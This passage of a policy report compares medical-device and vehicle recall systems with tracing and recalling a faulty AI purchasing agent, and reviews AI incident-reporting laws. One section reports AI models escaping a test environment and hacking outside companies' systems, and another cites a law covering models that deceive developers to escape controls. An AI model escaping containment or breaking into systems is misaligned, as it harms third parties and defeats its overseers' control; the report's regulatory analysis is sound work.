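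Another federal office, ONC, may be working in the opposite direction. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 certification requirements for health record software, including the one for a list of implants. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in October and removed 14 requirements, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). If the implant list is one of the 14, hospitals will depend on their software suppliers to keep the field voluntarily.

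### The missing space on the insurance claim

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Unique Device Identifiers Improve Safety and Quality* (2016) argued that the device identifier had to be in both health records and insurance claims, because neither would be enough alone. For example, a hospital's records may be of little help once a patient moves to another city, but the same insurer may still cover the patient, and its claims could show which device a surgeon implanted ten years earlier.

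MedTech Dive reports that in 2016 government inspectors found Medicare couldn't properly track what it spent on replacing recalled or defective devices, because claims didn't record which device a patient had. The inspectors wanted claims for implants to include the part of the unique device identifier (UDI) that identifies the model.

Ten years later, the standard insurance claim still has no place for a device's identifier. X12, a private standards body, writes the format for electronic claims, and the government decides which version insurers and hospitals must use. X12 added a space for the half of the identifier that gives the device's model to version 8020. In June 2023, when version 5010 was in force, the government's advisory committee on health data (NCVHS) recommended against adopting 8020 (*Recommendation Letter Updated Version of X12 Standard*, 2023). The FDA replied the following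 month that it was disappointed (*NCVHS Recommendation on the Updated Version of the X12 Standard*, 2023).

X12 tried again in December 2025 with a newer version, 8060. WEDI, a health-industry group, asks companies in its consultation, *Statement Submissions on Benefits and Impacts of Implementing X12 Version 00860 Transactions*, what the change would cost and achieve, to help CMS evaluate it. According to X12, CMS would then have to draft a proposed rule and a final rule before anyone had to use the new version.

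An insurance claim that included only the model half of the identifier would still be of limited use in a recall. If the manufacturer recalled one lot of pacemaker leads, the insurer could list everyone with that model but couldn't tell who had a lead from the faulty lot. Many people with unaffected leads would get an alarming letter.

Existing billing codes identify devices even less precisely. Choi and colleagues found that one Korean insurance code could cover up to 104 UDIs, and that a code for artificial hip heads also included adapter sleeves, a different part. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* cites a wider Korean study of 42,171 insurance claim codes. Only 32.62% of the codes matched any registered UDI, and those that did covered 53 UDIs on average.

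The same paper describes a Chinese approach that gives hospitals a stronger reason to scan. It links the device code to the insurance code, and staff scan each product when it enters the stockroom, when it leaves, when they use it, and when they claim reimbursement. A hospital that skipped a scan would presumably have trouble getting paid. China will extend compulsory UDIs to all Class II devices, its middle risk group, in June 2027.

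### Recall notices without the code

Even if a hospital has scanned every lead and can search its records in minutes, it needs the recall notice to know what to search for.

AHRMM's *Unique Device Identifier (UDI) Impacts on Recall Management Executive Summary* (2021) describes how companies sent recall notices. AHRMM is an association of hospital supply managers, and its working group included more than 70 people from hospitals, manufacturers, distributors, software companies and the FDA. The group found that manufacturers sent hospitals paper letters by post or courier, while most companies reported recalls to the FDA by emailing PDF and Excel files. Staff at the FDA, the distributors and the hospitals then each typed the details into their own systems.

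The letters also differed in content. The group compared six recalls in Class I, the most serious category, and found that manufacturers had supplied 17 kinds of information, only eight of which appeared in all six. A hospital using software to read the letters couldn't have relied on finding the other nine.

Hospitals estimated that a recall took between 16 and 104 hours of staff time, depending on its type and size. One hospital organisation handled 42 Class I recalls in a year at an estimated cost of $20,166, or about $480 each, not counting the cost of failing to find a patient. That is a small sum for a hospital, which may partly explain why managers didn't rush to buy a better system.

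Everyone in the group agreed that including the UDI in recall information would make patients safer and save time. Manufacturers said the biggest obstacle was that neither the FDA nor their customers explicitly required it. The group also warned that the code would do little good on paper, because somebody would still have to type it in. These findings come from surveys, interviews and six selected recalls, among people who mostly wanted UDIs to succeed, so the hours are estimates and the comparison is illustrative. The description of the paper process is more reliable, because the letters' senders and recipients gave the same account.

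According to Strain, who co-chaired the group, only 18% of US device recalls in 2020 included the UDI. With more than 2,900 recalls in an average year, that would mean well over 2,000 without one. But Strain's article gives no source for the 18% and doesn't explain how the recalls were counted. The figure may be too low, because Healthcare Purchasing News' *Anything but Standard* reports that some manufacturers included part of the UDI in the notice without labelling it as such. A count of notices that mentioned a UDI would miss these, although a hospital clerk might miss them too. The 18% is best read as an informed estimate, which suggests that most notices lacked a recognisable code.

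The FDA's public recall search had a related flaw, according to the same article. It offered one box for a product code, and users could not tell which of several codes the manufacturer had used.

### Europe's duty and its late database

European law requires hospitals to store the UDIs of some devices, which US law did not require. According to *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*, the duty also applies to clinics and covers implants in Class III, the highest risk class. A dentist who uses a bone graft made from animal tissue, for example, has to keep its code. Member states can extend the duty to other devices.

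Europe was much slower to build the shared database. The European database on medical devices (EUDAMED) is supposed to let the public look up a device, its manufacturer and its safety certificates. The EU planned to have it running in 2020, but it was still not fully working in January 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission made four of the database's six parts compulsory from 28 May 2026. These include the registers of companies and devices, but not the part for reports of serious incidents and the corrections that follow them.

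A patient with a faulty implant needed the hospital to have stored the device's code and a public register in which to look it up. For several years, a European hospital could be legally required to store the code without having a complete public register to check it against, while an American hospital had a public register but no duty to store the code.

### Who would store an agent's code

The purchasing agent's developer is in the same position as the device manufacturer. It could attach the code 4.2:83017 to every payment request, by choice or because a law required it, but that would not oblige the bank to keep the code. The bank might save only the amount, the date and the two account numbers, as it does for other payments.

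The deployer knows which copies it runs, so it could replace version 4.2 without the bank's records. Those records matter because each business has to find out which of its past payments came from the faulty version. If neither its bank nor its accounting software stored the code, someone will have to read through the invoices one by one, much as hospital staff read through patient files.

Certified hospital software already had a field for the UDI, but the field often stayed empty because filling it was nobody's duty and brought the hospital no obvious benefit. Agents' codes could go unrecorded for the same reason, even though storing them should be easier. A nurse has to find the right barcode with a patient on the table, while a program can save a code with every transaction with little effort. A bank would probably keep agents' codes if they helped it settle disputes over who had authorised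 a payment. A supplier that receives the money has no such reason, and neither does a small online shop that sells to agents all day.

Regulators could give record-keepers a reason to keep the codes where the market doesn't. One way, as in Medicare's rule, is to tie the duty to money the record-keeper already receives. A payment network, for instance, could make a bank bear the loss from a forged invoice if the bank had discarded the agent's code. The rule would have to specify the whole code, because a field that stored only "purchasing agent" would mix good versions with bad ones, as the Korean insurance codes did.

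The recall notice should also give the affected version number, such as "4.2", in a standard format. Customers' accounting software can then search for that number and list the payments to check before anyone reads the notice. A letter about "certain versions of our payment assistant" would leave each customer to work out whether it is affected.

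## Who notices a defect and who can order a recall

A version number can identify which agents to recall, but somebody must first decide to issue the recall. The identifier 4.2:83017, for example, doesn't show that the agent pays forged invoices. Someone has to collect the complaints and recognize that they have a common cause, and someone must have the power to make the developer act.

Codes make a pattern easier to see. If 40 businesses report forged invoices and 35 of them name version 4.2, an analyst has a reason to look at that version. The analyst also needs to know how many agents run it, a number that a registry could supply. Thirty-five complaints would be alarming if 1,000 copies were running, but perhaps unremarkable among 100,000 if other purchasing agents fail just as often. Codes and a registry don't help, however, if the 40 businesses complain to 40 different banks, help desks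 and police forces.

### Who finds faulty medical devices

The Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of them, or 96%. The FDA identified it in 145, formally requested a recall in one more, and ordered no recalls.

Manufacturers should find most defects first, because they receive the complaints and the returned devices. But the 96% covers only defects that led to a recall. If a company ignores a defect and the FDA doesn't catch it, it isn't counted.

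The FDA looks for such cases by reading reports and inspecting factories. The reports cover deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file them, and patients and doctors may. Officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 every working day. In 2023 an inspector learned that a company's warming blankets, which treat hypothermia, had burned patients' skin. The company had not reported the burns as the law required, so reading reports would not have revealed them. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

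Reports led to warnings sooner for a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. The FDA wrote to health care providers about the reports in 2022, and the manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later. However, the company did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths.

### What the FDA can order

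In 1990, Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls of medical devices. The agency must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. After giving the company a chance for a hearing, the FDA can either cancel the order or extend it to a recall.

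The FDA has used this power four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The last time was in 1992. Companies almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one, so the power may work mainly as a threat. GAO's figures can't show how many companies would have acted without it.

In a voluntary recall, the company decides the details. The FDA reviews the company's plan and can recommend changes, but officials said they can't require them. In one case, a manufacturer proposed changing a device's instructions when the FDA thought the device should come off the market. The manufacturer agreed to remove it only after emails and several teleconferences. The FDA could instead have ordered a mandatory recall, a process officials described as slow and expensive.

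Staff shortages weaken the agency's checks on whether a recall has worked. Officials told GAO that they often don't read companies' status reports or visit hospitals to see whether the notice arrived, because they give priority to the most serious recalls and the early stages of each recall. They had begun hiring three more recall staff and a contractor, but stopped because of a federal hiring freeze in early 2025.

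Delays are worst at the last step, when a company reports that it has finished and the FDA decides whether it made all reasonable efforts. The FDA is supposed to decide within three months, but it missed that target in 74% of cases. For Class I recalls, the most serious, the decision took 263 business days on average, or about a year, and the longest took 882. The company may have fixed the dangerous devices long before then, but until the FDA decided, hospitals and patients had only the company's word for it.

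### Complaints about breathing machines

Philips Respironics made breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea and other conditions. The foam used to reduce the machines' noise could break down and release toxic material into the user's lungs. Philips began recalling millions of the machines in June 2021.

An investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had received thousands of complaints before the recall and had not passed them on to the FDA. The FDA had itself received hundreds of complaints over many years and never ordered a recall. The agency says it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns.

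Each machine had a serial number, which owners later used to check whether theirs was affected. Outsiders could not use the number to find the defect, because most of the complaints that would have shown the pattern were in Philips's own files. US law already required manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but Philips judged whether black particles in a customer's breathing hose met that test.

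Some patients kept using their machines for months or years after the recall because they had not heard about it. In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify patients and others properly. The law lets the agency do this without issuing a full recall order.

Since 2021 the FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines. A report doesn't establish that the foam caused the death. Philips, which says the foam caused "no appreciable harm", agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault. A well-publicised recall also prompts people to report things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so the number of reports depends on publicity as well as harm. A regulator that waits for more reports before ordering a recall may not get them until after the recall.

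### Two ignition switches with one part number

General Motors and the regulator both received evidence of a faulty ignition switch, but for years neither connected the pieces. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about ten years after it first heard of Cobalts stalling. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

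GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but treated this as an inconvenience to customers, because they didn't realise that the airbags depended on the position of the ignition switch. Other staff were investigating crashes in which the airbags didn't inflate. A Wisconsin state trooper connected the two problems in a report on a fatal crash in 2006. Both GM and NHTSA had that report by 2007.

That year an NHTSA official proposed investigating the airbags, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. An agency panel decided against it because the cars' record didn't stand out from that of similar models. NHTSA reviewed the matter again in 2010 and still opened no investigation. Its staff were comparing the cars' airbag failures with those of other models, but the cause appeared in the agency's records under stalling.

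The defect became harder to trace in 2006, when a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but the part kept its old number. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in older cars, but they could find no record of a change that would explain it. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a 2010 crash found the change by comparing the switch from her car with a newer one.

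The reused number also made the recall much larger. Mechanics might have put leftover weak switches into newer cars during repairs, and GM couldn't tell which cars had them. So it recalled about 824,000 more vehicles in the United States, although it believed only about 5,000 weak switches were unaccounted for. Each car had its own VIN, but a VIN doesn't show which switch a mechanic installed.

The purchasing agent's developer could cause the same confusion by fixing the invoice reader without announcing it or changing the version number from "4.2". Complaints would fall, and nobody outside the company would know why. A customer who restored an old backup would then have the faulty reader under a version number that everyone believed was safe.

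### Duties to report AI incidents

In July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws of their own.

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit | Code in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Draft form asks for the software version, not the instance |
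| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The model, not the instance |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | None required |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to those for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the law. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of this data. Article 73 requires the provider to report any serious incident, which includes deaths,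 serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities of the country where it happened.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The time limits in the table run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

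It is less clear when these duties will take effect in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments delayed the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, whereas Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. For recruitment software and the other listed uses, that is December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, so December 2027 is probably the date that matters in practice.

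The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft of the form providers would fill in. It has boxes for the system's registration number in the EU database, its software version, its serial number and the estimated number of users affected. It also has boxes for a batch number and the date on which the "manufacturer" became aware of the incident, so it seems to borrow from forms for physical products. It has no box for an identifier of the running instance, although a provider could enter one under "serial number". It also has no separate boxes for the language model inside the product or the tools connected to it. If two recruitment agents from different companies failed because of a model they shared, their reports might not show that they shared it.

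Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks have had a separate duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, and the Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under the code, developers should name the model involved and include any related patterns they have found, such as near misses. This information could help a regulator connect cases that look separate.

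California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. A developer must report, for example, if it loses control of a model and someone is injured, or if a model deceives the developer to escape its controls outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The report goes to the state's emergency services office and must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't explicitly require a version number. Members of the public can also report incidents, which gives the office at least one source other than the developers.

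New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The power to act on these reports also differs. In the EU, national authorities can order the recall of a high-risk system, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The California and New York laws provide for fines but do not let the offices that receive the reports order a recall. If a developer there reported a dangerous fault in a model but left it running, the state would have to use other laws to stop the model.

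### The first incidents in Europe

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

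Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but it doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay inside a laboratory but reached outside systems doesn't clearly fit either category.

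According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. The Commission evidently doesn't have a full count of its own. Several civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers tell them. FDA inspectors did this kind of verification when they found the unreported burns.

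### Finding the cause of an agent's mistake

Suppose the reports about version 4.2 do reach one investigator, who has a copy of a forged invoice that the agent paid. If the investigator tests the agent with the same invoice, it may well refuse to pay, because the same input can produce different outputs.

If the agent pays this invoice in 2% of attempts, an investigator who tries it 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times) of seeing no failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 150 attempts, so a few successful attempts by the developer prove very little. Showing that version 4.3 had cut the rate from 2% to 1% would take more than 2,000 attempts with each version, by the usual statistical standards. Software can run tests on this scale cheaply, but a business that lost €400 is unlikely to organise them.

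Even after the investigator can reproduce the failure, the cause may lie in several places. Suppose the invoice reader drops a line about a change to the supplier's bank details, the seller instructs the agent to pay promptly to earn a discount, and the language model accepts a supplier's name as sufficient proof. Changing any one of these might prevent the payment, and each company could show that its own part works well with other components.

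An investigator can separate the causes by replaying the incident and changing one component at a time. This requires a record of the invoice, the agent's instructions and memory, what each tool returned, and the version of every component on the day of the incident. But by then the model's developer may have withdrawn the old model, and an outside tool may return a different answer. A business that recorded only the version number "4.2" could not rebuild the agent that made the mistake.

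Fixing the agent quickly can destroy the same evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This need not delay a software repair, because the provider can store an exact copy of the faulty version before replacing it.

Another difficulty is that incident reports go to different regulators depending on who built the model. When one company develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises the system and receives the reports. When a seller builds on another company's model, the reports go to national authorities. An authority that can't get the information it needs about the model may ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with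 clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for each company, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. They also think agents widen the gaps between what model developers, system providers and deployers each know.

The purchasing agent falls into one of these gaps. It isn't a high-risk system, so its seller has no duty to report under Article 73. The underlying model's developer might have to report under Article 55 if the fault lies in the model and the losses amount to serious harm to property. If the fault lies in the invoice reader, probably nobody has to report. The duty to report therefore depends on the cause, which an investigator may be unable to find without the reports.

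US device law partly avoids this by requiring a hospital to report a death when a device may have caused or contributed to it. The hospital doesn't have to determine whether the device, the nurse or the software was at fault. A similar rule for agents could require a bank or business to report a suspected failure with the full code and the time of the transaction, and leave finding the cause to someone who can see the other reports.

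## How many recalled vehicles are repaired

Road vehicles provide the best evidence of how often recalled products are repaired, because US manufacturers must report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers cars, vans and pickups that the major manufacturers recalled from 2010 to 2022. About 15 months after a repair became available, owners had brought in 61% of them for repair. All of these vehicles had VINs, so difficulty telling them apart explains very little of the 39% shortfall.

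### From defect report to repair

Suppose a carmaker discovers that the brake hoses are cracking on 100,000 cars it built between 2016 and 2018. It has five working days to notify NHTSA and can face a penalty if it is late, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024). In its defect report, the carmaker has to identify the affected vehicles, describe the danger and explain how it plans to fix the defect for free.

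The carmaker can list the VINs from its production records, but those records don't show who owns the cars now. Most manufacturers buy that information from data companies, which collect it from state motor vehicle departments. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why this information is often wrong. Some states supply several addresses, a phone number and an email address, but others supply only one postal address. If a driver's toll-road account shows a newer address than the state's records, the data company's software may choose the old one.

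The company must send owners a letter by first-class post within 60 days of the defect report, and NHTSA reviews a draft. If the repair isn't ready, the letter is only an interim warning, and the company must write again when owners can book an appointment. Potter reports in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* that Honda will start sending interim letters on 18 December 2026 for a recall of 810,592 vehicles.

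The owner then takes the car to a dealer for that make, which repairs it for free. The manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. If too few owners respond, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to notify them again.

### Calculating the completion rate

NHTSA uses this formula:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

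"Remedied" includes cars that a dealer inspected and found to be sound, as well as cars returned to inventory.

Suppose a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars to replace their brake hoses. Dealers replace the hoses on 60,000 cars and find that another 3,000 don't need the repair. Owners have exported 2,000 cars and scrapped 7,000, and thieves have taken 1,000. The carmaker subtracts those 10,000 from the total, which leaves 90,000. It then divides the 63,000 cars that dealers repaired or cleared by 90,000 and reports a completion rate of 70%. The other 27,000 cars still need to be inspected or repaired.

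Dividing by all 100,000 cars would give 63%, which would make the recall look worse than it was, because scrapped cars are no longer a danger. Exported cars can still hurt people, but in other countries. However, subtracting scrapped and exported cars also allows the rate to rise without any more repairs. If the carmaker wrongly listed another 10,000 cars as scrapped, it would divide 63,000 by 80,000 and report 79%.

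Companies sometimes wrongly class vehicles as unreachable. States have different rules for recording scrapped cars, and one organisation that NHTSA consulted found that companies had mislabelled as many as half of the vehicles in transit as unreachable. In the Takata airbag recall, manufacturers classed up to 30% of some groups of older vehicles as unreachable.

NHTSA acknowledges that it can't verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired or properly subtracted, because manufacturers send totals without enough detail to check. In 2018 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that NHTSA's staff were not verifying completion rates, according to Good Morning America. The public measure of how well US recalls work therefore depends on manufacturers' own figures.

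### Results by age and waiting time

NHTSA's study covers 3,297 recalls and about 336 million vehicles, counting a vehicle once for each time it was recalled. The agency took each recall's figures from the fifth quarterly report, so that older recalls wouldn't look better just because there had been more time for repairs. It also weighted recalls by size. For example, Fiat Chrysler fixed all of the roughly 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of the 3,000 in another. The weighted average is 89%, whereas a simple average would be 93%.

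The major manufacturers' yearly repair rate ranged from 52% for recalls in 2015 to 69% for those in 2022. The rate varied much more with vehicle age and how long owners had to wait for a repair.

| Type of recall | Vehicles remedied by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle 0–3 years old | 84.1% |
| Oldest vehicle 4–9 years old | 62.6% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old | 34.2% |
| Repair available within 60 days | About 67% |
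| Repair not available for a year | About 45% |

The age figures cover recalls from 2018 to 2022, and the waiting times cover 2010 to 2022. Another edition of the study, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), swapped the rates for the two older groups and gave about 80% and 50% for the two waiting times. The table uses the corrected edition.

Age may affect repair rates more than the table suggests. Manufacturers report one total for each recall, even if it covers several model years, as 55% of these recalls did. NHTSA classified each recall by its oldest vehicle, so the "10 or more" group includes some fairly new cars, which probably raise its average repair rate. A ten-year-old car's chance of repair could be well below 34%.

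The effect of waiting is harder to isolate because some of the longest waits were for Takata airbags, many of them in old cars whose owners might not have responded to a prompt offer either. NHTSA built a statistical model using the age of the oldest vehicle, the wait and the manufacturer, but it predicted the completion rate to within 10 percentage points for only 61% of the recalls. Owners' incomes and how dangerous they thought the defect was may explain some of the remaining variation, but the agency has no data on either.

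In its latest annual report, NHTSA (2026) gives average completion rates of 67.0% for recalls that began in 2023 and 73.4% for those that began in 2024. These figures include heavy vehicles and school buses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 61%. They also don't show a clear improvement, since the equivalent figure for 2018 was 73.0%.

The same report shows that long waits are common in large recalls. From 2021 to 2025, manufacturers had a repair ready within two months in 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls included only 53% of recalled vehicles. About a fifth of recalled vehicles were in recalls where the repair took more than six months to be ready. A carmaker can quickly find parts for 600 cars but may need a new production line to make enough for two million.

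### Why owners don't respond

GAO reviewed a decade of research and interviewed 27 organisations, including carmakers and safety groups, about why owners do or don't get recalled vehicles repaired. It identified five main factors: convenience, how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is, whether the owner knows about the recall, the supply of parts, and the vehicle's age.

Age matters largely because it makes other problems worse. The buyer of a new car usually returns to the dealer for warranty servicing, and the dealer has their phone number and may hope to sell them another car. Ten years later, the car may belong to a third owner who uses an independent garage and has never dealt with the manufacturer.

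NHTSA reports that in older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. At that rate, a mailing list that nobody updated would be right for only about half of the vehicles after two years (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Other evidence suggests this is realistic. One manufacturer estimated that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. When canvassers visited owners' homes in a trial, nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because someone had sold the car or moved.

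Even so, recall completion rates are higher for vehicles than for other products NHTSA oversees, such as tyres and child seats. NHTSA attributes this mainly to state vehicle registration, which makes it easier for manufacturers to find owners. A register of owners helps even when many of its entries are out of date.

A recall letter that reaches the right person may still not lead to a repair. Researchers working on the Takata recall interviewed owners who had received several notices and couldn't remember any of them. Others had read the notice but thought the airbag might simply not inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. Some assumed that the offer of a free repair was a scam or a sales pitch. The researchers found that the words "explode" and "kill" prompted more owners to act than "defective" or "faulty".

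The repair is free, but owners have to make time for it. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not responding, and a 2024 survey produced about the same figure. Only half the owners in the Takata research were willing to travel as far as ten miles. A plumber whose van is in a dealer's workshop all day may lose a day's income. A software update sent to the car removes most of this burden, and NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls carried out this way have very high completion rates.

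### The Takata airbags

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata is the largest vehicle recall in US history, covering about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Heat and humidity can gradually damage the chemical that inflates the airbag. In a crash, the metal inflator may then explode and throw fragments at the driver and passengers. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400 since 2009, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

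Progress was slow at first. By December 2016, manufacturers had replaced 12.5 million inflators, about 18% of the number they then expected to recall (Claims Journal, 2016). New inflators were in short supply, and many of the cars were old.

NHTSA began coordinating the recalls in 2015, using powers it rarely needs. It decided which cars would get parts first, based on their age and the climate they had been in, and an independent monitor supervised the work until the end of 2020. Manufacturers had to contact owners at least monthly in several ways, such as by phone, social media and certified post. They wrote in both English and Spanish and used pictures to show the danger. Many also offered towing, a loan car or a mechanic who came to the owner's home.

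These efforts worked even on some very old vehicles. For one group of 2006 Ford Rangers, which owners were warned not to drive, the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, according to NHTSA. The rate for the most dangerous Hondas, 2001 to 2003 models, reached 96%. Owners who don't answer one letter may therefore still be persuaded to get the repair.

GAO put the overall completion rate for the Takata recalls at almost 80% in January 2024, with up to about 14 million airbags still unrepaired. That rate is much higher than the 61% for recalls in general, but the 61% is measured after 15 months, and manufacturers had spent years on the Takata repairs. Fiat Chrysler's US company had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators but still had about 225,000 vehicles with open Takata recalls in February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require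 Recall Completion*.

The recall is also still growing. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.1 million more US vehicles with a type of Takata inflator that they had considered safer because it contains a drying agent. None of these inflators has ruptured so far. Independent testers had measured how the chemical was ageing and simulated what would happen next, so the companies could act before anyone was hurt.

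Honda's part of the new recall covers cars that were originally sold or later registered in 14 hot and humid states and territories. A VIN identifies a 2013 Civic but doesn't show whether it was later registered in Florida, so Honda also needs registration records. The cars date from 2012 and 2013. In past recalls where the oldest vehicle was at least ten years old, about a third of the vehicles were repaired within 15 months, so Honda will probably have to do much more than send letters.

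### Letters from the state

Owners may be more likely to open a letter from the office that issues their licence plates than one from a carmaker. In 2019 several state motor vehicle departments worked with manufacturers to send Takata recall notices on the state's letterhead to about 4.6 million owners. NHTSA reports that repair rates rose substantially in all of these states, in some cases by more than 300%. By November 2020, 18 states had joined and the letters had reached more than 6.5 million owners.

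The size of a 300% increase depends on the starting rate. If 1% of the remaining owners were booking a repair each month, a 300% increase would raise that to 4%. This would be a great improvement for the price of a stamp, but most owners would still not have booked a repair that month.

States can also add recall notices to paperwork that owners already have to deal with. NHTSA has paid four states to do this, usually with the yearly registration renewal. In Maryland, owners had fixed about 37% of the recalls listed in these notices by the end of the programme. Almost half of those repairs were for recalls at least two years old, which suggests that the notices reached people whom earlier letters had missed.

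Across the four states, the notices covered 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had the repairs done for nearly 2 million of them, about a fifth, while the programmes were running. Some of these owners would have gone to a dealer anyway. The programmes had no comparison group of similar owners who received no notice, so the figures can't show how many repairs the notices caused.

Other organisations have better contact details than carmakers do. Virginia's toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders whose cars had open Takata recalls, and the repair completion rate was eight to ten times higher than with other methods. One insurer's joint letter with a manufacturer did 350% better than the manufacturer's usual messages. At one auction house, mechanics repaired about 90% of the cars with open recalls that passed through, since the cars were already there and owners didn't have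 to bring them in.

These trials were mostly small, and the companies that ran them chose where to try them. NHTSA concedes that there is little peer-reviewed research on what persuades owners to act. Still, messages consistently worked better when they came from someone who knew where the owner lived and wasn't trying to sell a car. Such help is voluntary, however, and many insurers have declined because they fear lawsuits or damage to their brands.

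In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to require electronic recall notices as well as letters. NHTSA proposed a rule in 2016 and a revised version in January 2025, but had not finished it by April 2026. A carmaker can still meet its legal duty to notify an owner by mailing a letter, even if the owner left that address years ago.

### No duty to get the car repaired

US law bans dealers from selling new cars with open recalls and bans rental companies from renting out cars with open recalls. Dealers can still sell used cars with open recalls, a gap that NHTSA links to deaths. The law doesn't require private owners to get their cars repaired, and NHTSA has no power to make them.

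Some other countries put more pressure on owners. Germany can withdraw the registration of a car whose owner ignores a recall. It also makes the manufacturer confirm that parts are available before the recall starts, so owners don't lose the use of their cars because parts are unavailable. Japan and Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and Australia reported that manufacturers had completed 99.9% of its recall. Australia may have counted missing and scrapped cars differently from the United States, but the gap between the two countries' completion rates is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

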